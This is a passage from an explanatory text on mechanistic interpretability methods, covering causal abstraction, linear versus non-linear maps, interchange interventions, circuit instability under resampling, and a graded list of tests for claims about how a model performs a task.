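A map more flexible than a rotation is even more likely to find variables that aren't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction, in the sense researchers usually test, of any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the state in every layer still identifies the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has a state that leads to it. The map can then act as a lookup table that, for each combination of original and counterfactual inputs, makes the swapped state one that leads to the algorithm's answer.

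They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested small Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm that first determines which of the two names is repeated. With a reversible neural network as the map, IIA reached 100% even on models with random weights. The largest map fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

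*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the proof but not the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. If the map exists, it gives control over the network in the algorithm's terms, and in that minimal sense the network implements the algorithm. A good explanation should also predict what the model will do on inputs not used to find the map, which a lookup table can't do. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its IIA was low. By contrast, the 2025 paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies within a range when the currency changes to Turkish lira.

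Another argument for linear maps is that a head reads the residual stream by multiplying it by $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, so it can pick out a direction but can't undo an arbitrary scrambling. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps rose over training roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not justify it formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task. It is also uncertain whether models store everything linearly, so a failed linear search doesn't prove that a variable is absent. According to the reply, no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence strong that networks encode some concepts that way.

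Two kinds of control follow from these results. The first is to train the same kind of map where it should fail, either on a copy of the model with random weights or on a nonsense rule like the one about gender and verbs. Only the margin by which the original map beats these scores is evidence about the trained model. The second is to test the original map, without retraining it, on new names, new sentence patterns and longer lists.

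The reply also lists three criteria for a state to represent something: the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. Tests of binding rarely check for misrepresentation, although this would be easy to do. If the model wrongly answers "Oslo", the second city in the text, when asked about Ann, a vector that represents the city's position should hold "second". Patching that vector into another text about three people should then make the model answer with the second city in that text.

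### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass these tests. Earlier work by Méloux and colleagues showed that one network can match several algorithms and that several incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria. More data would not help distinguish candidates that fit equally well, but an intervention for which they predict different results would. The three-name test does this for names and places.

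Different circuits can also result from noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied automated methods that score every connection in a model and keep the highest-scoring ones. When they measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one text at a time, the standard deviation across texts was often about half the mean. The fast approximations that most researchers use for larger models were noisier, with standard deviations often above the mean.

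They then drew new samples of texts from the same dataset, with replacement, and repeated the whole search 100 times. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. For two circuits of equal size, that means about 72% of each circuit's connections also appear in the other. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average of 0.80, so the choice of sample mattered more than the wording.

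Changing the settings of the search could matter even more. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on a task of completing a date range with a later year, two versions of the same method found circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. One circuit had 10 connections and the other had 28, which means they shared 3. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, which could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller. Still, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of texts, so their performance is no reason to prefer either.

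On the indirect-object task, the circuits in the same model disagreed with the model on at least 69% of texts. Their instability shows little about the model's real mechanism, because none of them had captured it. Méloux and colleagues also count every connection equally, so a few important connections might appear every time while minor ones vary. They don't claim that instability proves there is no unique circuit. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

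### Which claim each test supports

The following order goes from cheap tests with modest conclusions to demanding ones that support more.

1. Write down the competing algorithms and choose texts on which they predict different answers. A high IIA on any other texts supports only the claim that the model does the task.
2. Patch the whole vector at one position, layer by layer. If "Oslo" wins, the vector carries the place in the list at that layer, or something that coincides with it in these texts.
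3. Patch one head's pattern, values and query separately. The pattern and values show whether the head's effect comes from where it attends or from what it finds there, and the query shows what it was looking for.
4. Block single links to establish that needed information travels between two positions. Use path patching for the narrower claim that one component affects the answer through another.
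5. Scrub everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant. If the model's behaviour survives, the hypothesis has left out little that matters on these texts, though it may include too much.
6. Learn a subspace or a mask and measure IIA on new pairs. Success means that someone can control the answer through that part of the model in the way the algorithm predicts.
7. Repeat the search on a random model and with a nonsense rule, ablate the subspace, and compare patched states with ordinary ones. A clear margin over the controls, damage from the ablation and patched values in the normal range make it likely that the model itself uses the subspace.
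8. Apply the result unchanged to new names, sentence patterns and list lengths, and repeat the search on resampled texts. Only then is there good reason to say that this is how the model does the task, and only for the range of texts tested.
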